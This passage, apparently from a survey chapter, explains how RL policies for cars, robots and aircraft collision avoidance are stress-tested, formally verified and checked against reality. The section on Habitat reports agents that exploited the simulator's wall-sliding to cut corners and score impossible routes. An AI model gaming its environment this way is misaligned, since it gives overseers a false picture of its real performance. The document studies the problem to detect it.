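The failure rate was estimated by drawing random configurations and accepting each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. This produces the best proposal distribution if the predictions are correct. If they are wrong but never zero, the estimate is still right on average, though it may vary much more.

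The table gives the number of episodes needed. The search figures are medians for five agents, and the rate figures are the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true rate.

| Task | First failure, random testing | First failure, with predictor | Failure rate, random testing | Failure rate, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
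| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a median of 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Computing time, including the time to train the predictor, fell 27-fold and 61-fold. For estimating the failure rate, the predictor reduced the number of episodes by only 14-fold and 34-fold, because an estimate has to represent all failures, whereas a search can stop at the first. The estimate's factor-of-three margin is also wide. For the humanoid, it would allow any answer between one fall in 37,000 episodes and one in 330,000.

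The approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar situations. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a risk equal to g(x) · h(θ), where g depends on the configuration x and h on the agent θ. Weak agents fail often, so the network can learn g quickly from them. Errors in h don't matter because h scales every prediction for the final agent equally and cancels out. But if the final agent has a weakness that its earlier versions lacked, the network may predict a low risk for the configurations that expose it. Those configurations will then seldom appear in the tests, and the estimate will usually be too low. If one does appear and the agent fails, the large weight on that failure will raise the estimate sharply.

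Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes, which provides good evidence for the assumption in those two tasks. A tester able to run that many episodes wouldn't need the predictor. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random testing and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the work, but it offers no protection when failures are too rare for random testing to find.

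### An adversary that looks for likely failures

Tests that vary only the starting configuration miss much of what can go wrong during an episode, such as a gust of wind or a faulty sensor reading. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent, the adversary, to choose such disturbances at every step. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) defines the goal as finding the most probable trajectory that ends in failure. In one of the paper's examples, the adversary controls a pedestrian at a crossing and the noise in a car's sensors.

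The adversary learns by RL, with its own reward. In the version that Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used for a truck, the reward at each step is:

- 0 if the truck has collided
- −α − c · d_min if the episode ends without a collision, where d_min is the smallest distance to another vehicle during the episode
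- log p(a) at every other step, where p(a) is the probability density of the disturbance a

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward for an episode with a collision is the log-probability of its disturbances. A collision whose disturbances have a log-probability of −40 scores −40, and a more likely one might score −25. If α is 1,000, an episode without a collision loses more than 1,000 points at the end. The adversary therefore learns first to cause a collision, and then to cause one with more likely disturbances. The distance term helps early in training, when there are no collisions to learn from, because it rewards near misses.

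Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. The bound holds only if the adversary has found the most likely failure, and RL can settle on a less likely one. The bound also doesn't limit the overall failure rate, because a million unlikely failures can add up to a substantial risk. Like importance sampling, the method needs a realistic model of the disturbances, including how other people and vehicles behave.

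### Sampling many kinds of failure

An adversary that has learned one way to cause a crash tends to repeat it. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, instead train a diffusion model to generate varied failures in proportion to how likely they are. Each example that the model generates is a whole sequence of disturbances. The procedure is:

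1. Draw disturbance sequences at random, simulate them, and score how close each came to a failure.
2. Train the model to generate sequences with a requested score.
3. Request scores between the current threshold and outright failure, and simulate the sequences that the model produces.
4. Lower the threshold so that a fixed share of the new sequences, 30% or 50%, falls below it.
5. Retrain the model on all the sequences so far that met the previous threshold, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

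Delecki and colleagues tested a diffusion model on a lunar lander with noisy position and orientation readings, which missed its pad about 5.6 times in 10 million landings. Measuring that rate by random testing took 2 billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. After 100,000 training runs, about 67% of the diffusion model's sequences made the lander miss. Adaptive stress testing did better, at 91%. But of 1,000 failures taken from the random runs, 88% had a nearby example generated by the diffusion model, and only 3% had one generated by adaptive stress testing.

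An older alternative, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly fits a simple distribution, such as a few bell curves, to the most dangerous samples so far. It found no failures of the lander. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that the method generated too few examples of two common kinds of collision and too many of a rare kind. The diffusion model in that study caused collisions with up to 21.34% of its noise samples.

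A collection of realistic failures isn't enough to estimate the overall failure rate, r. If the model copied the failure distribution perfectly, its density at any failure x would be q(x) = p(x) / r, so every weight p(x) / q(x) would equal r. To use these weights, the tester would also need to calculate how likely the model was to generate each sequence. Delecki and colleagues mention this possibility but estimated their failure rates from random runs.

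### A commercial truck

In July 2026, Warner and colleagues applied two of these methods to a commercial truck planner. Most of the methods had previously been tried only on simple driving programs. The team included engineers from the trucking company Torc Robotics, which supported the work. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the disturbance is an error in that vehicle's perceived position. A simple driver model used in many earlier studies crashed in 40.1% of random runs, so the methods' success on it was weak evidence that they would work on a better planner.

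| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The figures 94.6% and 3.1% measure how often the adversary, a program trained to cause collisions, succeeded using sensor errors it chose, so neither is the truck's failure rate. The result also depends on the adversary's settings. When Warner and colleagues changed only its learning rate, the share of training runs with a collision fell from 96% to 3%, although the truck's planner was the same. Converting 94.6% or 3.1% into a failure rate would require a weight for every run, and they did not calculate these weights. The best evidence about the failure rate comes from the 2,000 random runs, which imply by the rule of three that it is below 0.15%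 for this scenario and this model of sensor error.

The log-probabilities help an engineer decide which collisions to study first. The collisions found by diffusion-based sampling needed much less extreme sensor errors, so they are more relevant to ordinary driving. The comparison is rough because each log-probability sums only the steps before the collision, and an earlier collision has fewer steps. Adaptive stress testing cost about 2 cents of computing per collision, compared with 52 cents for diffusion-based sampling.

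Warner and colleagues also analysed 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. They used principal component analysis, which summarises many similar sequences by a few typical shapes, and found three main patterns of sensor error. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The patterns also revealed a flaw in the search, in which the adversary made the error to the left that was necessary for the collision, then added an unnecessary error to the right just before impact.

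Diffusion-based sampling produced nine collisions. Warner and colleagues classified five as planner failures and the other four as unavoidable, because avoiding those four would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. On average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so earlier braking might have prevented some of the four.

Warner and colleagues modelled the sensor errors with a bell-shaped distribution, chosen as an upper limit on how bad a permitted sensor could be, rather than with measurements from a real truck. The standard deviation along the road was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. They argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. This argument is weaker for errors of a different shape, such as when a sensor stops detecting a vehicle. They did not test whether the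 collisions would occur on a real road.

### Reaching a failure in stages

Splitting methods estimate a rare probability by breaking it into more common steps. Suppose a car crashes in 1 of 10,000 episodes. The tester picks a series of distances to the nearest obstacle so that about a tenth of episodes get within the largest, a tenth of those get within the next, and so on down to zero. With four such stages, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. At each stage, the tester keeps the episodes that came closest, copies them and makes small random changes to the disturbances in the copies. The tester accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the episodes consistent with how likely the disturbances are in use. With 1,000 episodes per stage, the estimate takes about 4,000 episodes. Random testing would find an average of 0.4 crashes in that many.

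Stanford AI Lab lists multilevel splitting among the main ways to estimate a failure probability. The method needs a score that shows how close each episode came to failure. Uesato and colleagues gave this requirement as a reason for not using such classical methods on a humanoid robot, since they recorded only whether it fell. Kruse and colleagues say the method's random changes may take many rounds to reach every kind of failure, and Delecki and colleagues report that it performs poorly when there are many disturbances to vary.

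Importance sampling is difficult with long episodes because an episode's weight is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose a tester shifts each of 200 independent sensor errors by a fifth of its standard deviation. An episode whose log weight is one standard deviation above the mean will then have almost 300 times the weight of an episode one standard deviation below it, so a few episodes dominate the estimate. Kruse and colleagues reduce the problem by assuming that a few combinations of disturbances cause most failures and fitting the proposal distribution to those combinations. In five test set-ups with 40 to 202 disturbance variables, including a fighter jet's ground-avoidance system, the most accurate estimate always came from a proposal of this kind.

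### Dense reinforcement learning

Driving is an extreme case of the same problem, because nearly all of it is uneventful. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) call the combination of very few dangerous events and very many variables the "curse of rarity". Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan introduced dense reinforcement learning in 2023 to train the simulated vehicles around the car under test to create danger at the right moments. According to Mcity, the university's test centre for automated vehicles, the training removes the long stretches in which everyone drives as expected and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light.

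The surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move only at a few chosen moments. This also limits how much the weights vary, because any step in which a vehicle behaves as it would in ordinary traffic has a weight of 1 and does not change the product. If only five steps in a thousand differ, the final weight is the product of five numbers. The Michigan team tested a real automated car on closed tracks among simulated vehicles and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The resulting crash rate still depends on how accurately the simulated drivers reproduce ordinary traffic.

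Later work has used the idea more for training than for testing. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) extended it from cars to robots in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They trained a network to predict which situations would end in failure, then collected more training data from those situations. Failure rates fell by 59% to 67% in walking and object-handling tasks, and by 8% to 25% on benchmarks for robots that follow written instructions. Training on dangerous situations can make a policy worse at ordinary ones, so they used the retrained policy only when the predicted risk was high and the original policy otherwise.

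The network's score only ranks situations by risk, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of failure. A tester can still use it to choose scenarios for importance sampling, because the weights depend on how often the tester draws each scenario, not on whether the score is accurate. An inaccurate score makes the estimate less precise, and if it leads the tester to exclude a scenario entirely, the estimate will omit any failures in that scenario, as with the dry floors in the robot example.

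## What can be proved about a trained policy?

Running more episodes without a failure lowers the limit on a policy's failure rate, but never to zero. Formal verification replaces individual episodes with calculations about whole sets of situations. When engineers say they have verified a policy, they may mean any of three results:

- Single decisions: for every observation in a stated set, the network's output stays within stated bounds. For example, a robot facing an obstacle never chooses "forward".
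- The closed loop: no trajectory from the permitted starting states ever reaches an unsafe state.
- Probability: the chance of reaching an unsafe state is no greater than a stated number.

Proofs about single decisions are the easiest to obtain. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the tools for them as the most mature in the field. It also points out that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up.

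### Bounding a single decision

Most of the networks in this work consist of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Consider a tiny policy that steers a robot along a corridor. Its input x is the robot's distance from the centre line, and its output y is how hard to steer:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the tester wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Bound propagation calculates the range of each neuron in turn. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds y between 0 and 2. This is inconclusive because 2 is above the limit. The two neurons can't both output 1, since x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the calculation doesn't account for this because it treats their ranges as independent.

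Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ = 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₂ = 0 and y is also at most 1. Since y stays within the limit in both halves, the property holds for every input between −1 and 1. If a tool can't prove or disprove the property for one half, it splits that half again, and it stops if it finds an actual input that breaks the property.

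Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. When x is between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two bounds gives y ≤ 1 without splitting, because the x terms cancel. Current tools combine linear bounds like these with branch and bound.

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Marzari and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Tools succeed in practice when most neurons each stay in one state across all the inputs being checked.

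### Following the closed loop

Reachability analysis extends the calculation over time. It starts with a set of states, bounds the actions the policy could take from them, computes the set of possible next states, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no trajectory can reach one. If the sets stop changing, the proof covers unlimited time.

The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with every step. Suppose the corridor robot halves its distance from the centre line at each step, so that x′ = x − 0.5x. If it starts between −1 and 1, it will be within 0.001 of the centre after ten steps. But a calculation that treats the position x and the correction 0.5x as unrelated subtracts something between −0.5 and 0.5 from something between −1 and 1, and concludes that x′ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten such steps the computed range is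 about ±58, which extends beyond the corridor walls.

Keeping the linear relationship between position and correction removes the error in this example. Real dynamics are curved, and a network has a kink at every neuron, so some error usually remains and becomes part of the starting set for the next step. Splitting the set into smaller pieces reduces the error but takes more computation. When a reachability proof fails, the policy may be dangerous, or the only unsafe states in the computed set may be ones the system can't reach.

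### Calculating a failure probability

Reachability analysis gives a one-in-a-billion gust of wind the same importance as an everyday breeze, while probabilistic model checking accounts for how likely each is. Model checking in general explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that all of them meet the specification or returns a counterexample, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains.

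The calculation starts from a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. Once the policy is fixed, nobody has any choices left to make, and the process becomes a Markov chain with transition probabilities

P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Let f(s) be the probability of eventually failing from state s. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 in any state from which failure is impossible. Everywhere else,

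f(s) = Σ P_π(s′ | s) · f(s′)

summed over the next states s′. This gives one linear equation for each state, and a computer can solve them together.

Suppose a robot is about to go through a doorway. It crashes with probability 0.01, ends up back where it started with probability 0.01, and otherwise gets through. Then

f = 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × f + 0.98 × 0

0.99 f = 0.01

f = 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101

A possible second attempt barely raises the risk. If the robot instead had to start again with probability 0.98 and got through with probability 0.01, the probability f of eventually crashing would be 0.01 / 0.02, or 50%, although the chance of a crash on each attempt would still be 1%. The answer is exact for the model, and the probability of a very rare failure takes no longer to calculate than that of a common one, which is a great advantage over sampling.

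The main obstacle is state explosion. Six variables with ten values each give a million states, and twelve give a trillion. Ten robots on a floor of 100 squares have up to 10²⁰ joint positions. Requirements that involve memory multiply the number of states further. In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, an office robot must keep visiting two rooms in turn, so the checker has to track which room comes next as well as where the robot is. Merging similar states makes the model smaller, but the guarantee still holds only if someone can bound the error this introduces.

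### Certificates

A certificate avoids following trajectories altogether. It is a function of the state that meets certain conditions, and the conditions involve only one step at a time. For safety without probabilities, the usual certificate is a barrier function B. The tester has to check that:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
2. B(s) > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 for every state s′ that can follow s under the policy.

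A trajectory that starts where B ≤ 0 can then never leave that region, so it never becomes unsafe. For the corridor robot, suppose the walls are 2 metres from the centre line and the robot starts within 1 metre of it. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 meets all three conditions, because each step halves |x|. This one short check proves that the robot stays safe for any number of steps, without a reachability computation for each step.

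When the environment is random, the equivalent is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises. The tester needs a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and satisfies

E[V(s′) | s] ≤ V(s)

in every other state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s is then at most V(s). If it were higher, the unsafe outcomes alone would bring the average of V above its starting value.

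For the doorway robot, V can be set to 1 for a crash, 0 for success and 0.02 at the door. The expected value after one attempt is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0102, which is below 0.02, so the failure probability is at most 2%. The true probability is 1.01%. A guess of 0.005 at the door would fail the check, because the expected value would be 0.01005, which is above 0.005.

Finding a suitable function is the hard part. Researchers often train a neural network to act as the certificate, then use verification tools to check its conditions. Marzari and colleagues say that this shifts the verification work without eliminating it. The conditions must hold over the whole region of interest, and the checker has to analyze the policy, the certificate and the dynamics together. If the certificate is a supermartingale, the checker also has to bound an average over all the random outcomes.

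### Shields

A shield checks each action while the system is running and replaces any that would be unsafe. Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Braking to match the other vehicle's speed uses up 10 metres of the gap. If the shield acts once a second and the policy's next action is to hold the car's speed, the gap will shrink by another 10 metres before the next check. The shield should therefore allow this action only if the gap is at least 20 metres. At 18 metres it would brake instead, leaving a gap of 8 metres.

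Shielding works for a policy of any size because it requires no proof about the network. But it does need accurate measurements, a model of the dynamics, and a safe action that is always available. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small tasks with discrete states.

Before deployment, developers can try to prove that a policy always obeys the same rule. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control envelope, a set of permitted actions already proved safe for unlimited time. It then checks whether the network chooses a permitted action in every state that the safety proof covers. If it does, the guarantee also holds for the system under the network's control. For a cruise-control policy, the tool either completed the proof or listed all the regions where the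 policy fails the check in 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance is the field's best-known test case. ACAS X is a family of systems that tell a pilot or a drone how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. One version, ACAS Xa, gives instructions to climb or descend and has become an international standard. Another, ACAS Xu, gives turning instructions to drones.

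Engineers did not train the original decision rules by trial and error. They wrote the problem as a Markov decision process, with penalties for near-collisions and for unnecessary alerts, and had a computer work out the value of every action in every state by repeatedly applying

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The result is a very large table. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two open-source imitations of ACAS X to study the process. The table for the vertical version, VerticalCAS, covers about 36 million states and takes up 1.22 gigabytes.

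Certified aircraft computers have little memory, so researchers proposed training neural networks to reproduce the tables. For an early ACAS Xu prototype, 45 networks of 300 neurons each reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000. The system switches between them according to the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude. The VerticalCAS networks choose the same instruction as the table only 94.9% of the time, so a proof about the table would not cover the networks.

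#### Proofs about single instructions

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used their new verification tool, Reluplex, to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One is that the system commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. These originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. At the 2026 neural network verification competition, three tools each solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property holds in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

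Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks. A turn in the right direction may still come too late, and the next instruction may reverse it.

#### Proofs about whole encounters

Julian and Kochenderfer used reachability analysis to check their imitation systems over whole encounters. For VerticalCAS, they divided the possible states into 653,600 cells, found every instruction the networks could give within each cell, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. They assumed the intruder flew level. Under this assumption, the set of reachable cells eventually stopped changing and included no near-collisions, which proved the system safe for unlimited time.

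They then weakened their assumptions until the proof failed. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but it failed at 6. It also failed if the pilot could take three seconds to respond, because the system kept reversing its instructions. With a rule against repeated reversals, the proof held again.

The turning version, HorizontalCAS, was harder to verify. Its proof took 227 hours of processor time for a single pair of aircraft speeds. Julian and Kochenderfer couldn't complete the proof when the two aircraft had equal speeds or when position measurements could be off by 5%.

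#### The prototype was unsafe

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran examined the original 45 networks across their full range of speeds. They assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every instruction, and an intruder that flew in a straight line.

Their method works backwards from every possible near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation once the aircraft are at the same altitude. It computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, keeps only the states in which the networks would have given the instruction that leads to the near-collision, and repeats. To make this manageable, the researchers rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. This left a finite number of possible inputs, so they could run the networks on every one.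 If the backward path reached a point where the intruder was still out of range, about 10 nautical miles away, they replayed the encounter on the original system, without rounding.

This usually produced a genuine near-collision in under a minute. In one example, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, and the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range but too late to avoid it. In another, the slow aircraft was already moving clear, and the system turned it back into the intruder's path, causing a near-collision that would not have happened without the system. Bak and Tran point out that the usual safety measure, which compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system, can look good even if the system causes some near-collisions itself.

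Random simulation would have revealed part of the problem. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their altitudes were converging. In the converging case, 150 million simulations produced no near-collision with the own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

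When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they did prove safety in 32 minutes. The proof applies to the system with rounded inputs. They suggest that designers could build the rounding into the real system, which would slightly reduce performance but make certification easier.

#### What later work proved

Teuber and colleagues returned to vertical collision avoidance in 2024, with networks of 270 neurons and a control envelope from earlier research. They considered intruders in level flight and left out the cases where the system gives no instruction. They checked eight networks, one for each previous instruction, and proved that the two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe for unlimited time. The other six were unsafe. For example, one network followed an instruction to climb with one to descend, which led to a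 near-collision six seconds later. A less exhaustive search with climbing or descending intruders also found failures in the two networks that had been proved safe for level flight.

This is consistent with the earlier VerticalCAS proof, which was for smaller networks in encounters that began before the system had given any instruction. Teuber and colleagues required the networks to be safe starting from every state the envelope's proof covers, including some a good network might never enter.

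### What is within reach in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from July 2026 on 3,373 problems in the main track. A tool solved a problem if it either proved the property or found a counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using an AI coding agent, solved 92%. The table compares some of the competition's results with the vertical collision-avoidance proof.

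| What the tools checked | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| An image classifier's answer when someone slightly alters the image | 138 million weights | 18 of 18 solved |
| Single ACAS Xu instructions over large regions | 13,000 weights, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 solved |
| Learned safety certificates over a whole state space | 1,000 to 4,000 weights, 2 to 6 state variables | 12 of 12 solved |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor's controller | 6 state variables | 80 of 80 solved |
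| Vertical collision avoidance for unlimited time | 270 neurons, 3 changing inputs | 2 networks safe, 6 unsafe |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The image classifier is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but each of its verification problems covers only small changes to one picture. Proofs about a policy's behaviour everywhere are still limited to small networks and a handful of variables. A tool could probably check how the walker responds to slight noise in one observation, even though its policy has 690,000 weights. Proving that the walker never falls would mean covering 24 inputs, 15 terrain settings and the physics of feet hitting the ground, which is far beyond anything in the table.

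The kind of network matters too. One tool reported proofs for all 200 of the competition's problems on vision transformers with two or three layers, and the next best reported proofs for 123. The designers had filtered out most problems with counterexamples, so these results were unlikely to expose a false proof. Verification tools do have bugs, and the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They eventually want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

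Marzari and colleagues list transformers, policies with memory and teams of agents among the open problems. They also found no standard benchmarks for closed-loop verification, which makes progress hard to measure.

Recurrent networks are harder to verify because their actions depend on an internal state built up from everything they have observed. Bounding that state with simple ranges includes combinations of values that no real history could produce, which causes false alarms. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that computing exactly how many of the possible internal states lead to a bad action is at least as hard as some of the hardest known counting problems. They instead train a classifier to recognise realistic internal states, then sample from those and report an estimate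 with a statistical error bound. The result is weaker than a proof and depends on how well the classifier represents the histories that occur in use.

Sampling can also help engineers find where a policy goes wrong. Marzari and colleagues report that, on a vertical collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map every unsafe input, while a sampling method mapped about 90% of them in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%. Such a map can guide retraining or show where a shield is needed.

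### Proofs about models and the real world

The main objection to these proofs is that they hold only for the modelled dynamics and the stated property. Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft, for example, assumes that the intruder never turns. Errors in a model can undermine a proof just as they can undermine a simulated test. And a proof that two aircraft stay 500 feet apart doesn't rule out a manoeuvre that sends one of them towards a third.

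Defenders of verification can reply that simulation also depends on a model and leaves cases untested. Teuber and colleagues trained a controller to steer an airship in wind and found that it performed very well on average. Verification then showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range, because of unlikely gusts that ordinary trials had missed.

A proof also makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can measure how far each one can be relaxed. An airline could compare Julian and Kochenderfer's requirement, a limit of 5 feet per second squared, with recordings of real pilots. An onboard monitor could check whether the aircraft is behaving as the model predicts, although a warning helps only if a safe response is still available. Failures under ideal assumptions are especially informative. The ACAS Xu prototype failed with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight, so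 neither noise nor an unusually aggressive opponent could explain the failures.

This reply is most convincing when engineers can reliably bound the dynamics, as they can for an aircraft's acceleration or turning rate. It is less convincing for a robot handling soft objects or a car among pedestrians, where bounds wide enough to be correct may allow so many possibilities that no policy could be proved safe. Even in aviation, a faster intruder that is determined to collide can defeat any avoidance system, so a proof has to assume that no such intruder is present.

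## Can results from a simulator be trusted in the real world?

Most of the failure counts and rates above come from simulators. The difference between an agent's performance in simulation and in reality is called the sim-to-real gap. It can mislead testers, because a faulty simulator may produce failures that would never happen on a real robot and hide others that would.

### Where simulators go wrong

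*X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, points out that tests on real robots automatically include sensor noise, contact between objects, control delays and the quirks of particular hardware. A simulator includes these only if someone has modelled them.

Contact is hard to model because a small error can determine whether a gripper holds an object or drops it. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated arm the stiffness and damping settings of the real arm's controller. The simulated arm followed a slightly different path from the real one and missed a drink can that the real arm had picked up with the same commands. They fixed this by adjusting the settings until the simulated arm reproduced recorded movements.

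Camera images cause similar problems. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base picked up the can in 29.3% of trials with one colouring of the robot's arm and in none with another. Li and colleagues checked this sensitivity on the real robot by covering its arm in gift wrap, and Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to zero.

Delays matter most when things move fast. If a simulator applies every command instantly but a real car moving at 20 metres per second takes a tenth of a second to process an image and start braking, the real car travels an extra 2 metres. Other people and vehicles are even harder to simulate, because they react to what the agent does.

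Even a simulator with perfect physics will give the wrong failure rate if it presents the wrong mix of situations. For example, if 1% of floors were wet in the simulator but 3% were wet in the real building, a robot that fails only on wet floors would fail three times as often in the building as in the simulator.

### An agent that cheated by sliding along walls

An agent that trains in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) documented this in Habitat, an indoor simulator that hosted a robot navigation competition in 2019. When a simulated robot hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as many video games do, whereas a real robot stops when its bumper touches a wall. Agents trained by RL used the sliding to cut corners. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, even if the line passed through a wall,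 so the agents got credit for impossibly short routes.

To measure the effect, Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory in 3D and ran the same tests in the room and in its simulated copy. They tested nine agents on five routes through each of three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, three times each, for a total of 810 runs. The real half took 40.5 hours. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between the two was only 0.18. (A correlation of 1 means that the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means that there is no such relationship.)

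Turning off sliding raised the correlation to 0.844. This figure is probably too favourable, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 settings (sliding on or off, at 11 levels of random movement error) and chose the best one using the same nine agents. The best setting had no movement error, although real robots make such errors, which suggests that the simulator modelled them badly.

In a larger set of scanned buildings, turning off sliding lowered the scores of agents that had trained with it by an average of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success with path length. Agents that had trained without sliding lost 0.17. Sliding therefore made the task easier for both groups, but more so for the agents that had learned to use it.

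### Ranking policies and predicting success rates

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about how often they fail, which a team needs to know before deploying one. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of real trials, but in 60%, 50% and 40% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks them correctly, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates is exactly 1, but every simulated rate is 30 percentage points too low.

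Li and colleagues aimed only for correct rankings when they built SIMPLER, a set of simulated test environments for two common robot arms. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm. These are their results for opening and closing drawers, with 54 planned real trials per policy:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
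|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 87.0% | 73.0% |
| RT-1, after 15% of training | 79.6% | 56.5% |
| RT-1-X | 63.0% | 59.7% |
| RT-2-X | 48.1% | 25.0% |
| Octo-Base | 33.3% | 22.7% |
| RT-1, start of training | 0% | 13.9% |

To score such rankings, Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A mistake therefore counts for more when the two policies' real success rates are further apart. In the drawer task, the simulator reversed only the second and third policies, whose real success rates differ by 0.166. Each of those two has a worst violation of 0.166 and the other four have none, so MMRV = 2 × 0.166 / 6 = 0.055.

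The success rates were much less accurate than the ranking. RT-2-X succeeded almost twice as often in reality as in simulation. The last policy's real score comes from only two trials because the operators feared the policy would damage the robot and stopped the test. The policy scored 13.9% in simulation, but that score did not reveal the risk to the robot.

Across about 1,500 episodes, SIMPLER's results correlated strongly with real-world results. The average correlation was 0.924 for six policies on three tasks with the first arm. Errors in physical properties had little effect on the correlation. When Li and colleagues varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and changed the gripper's friction, success rates moved by up to 15%, but the correlation for that task stayed above 0.95. However, the policies had learned from recordings of real robots, so they could not have learned the simulator's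 errors. An RL agent tested in the same simulator it was trained in, like the agents in Habitat, may show a weaker correlation.

### Later comparisons

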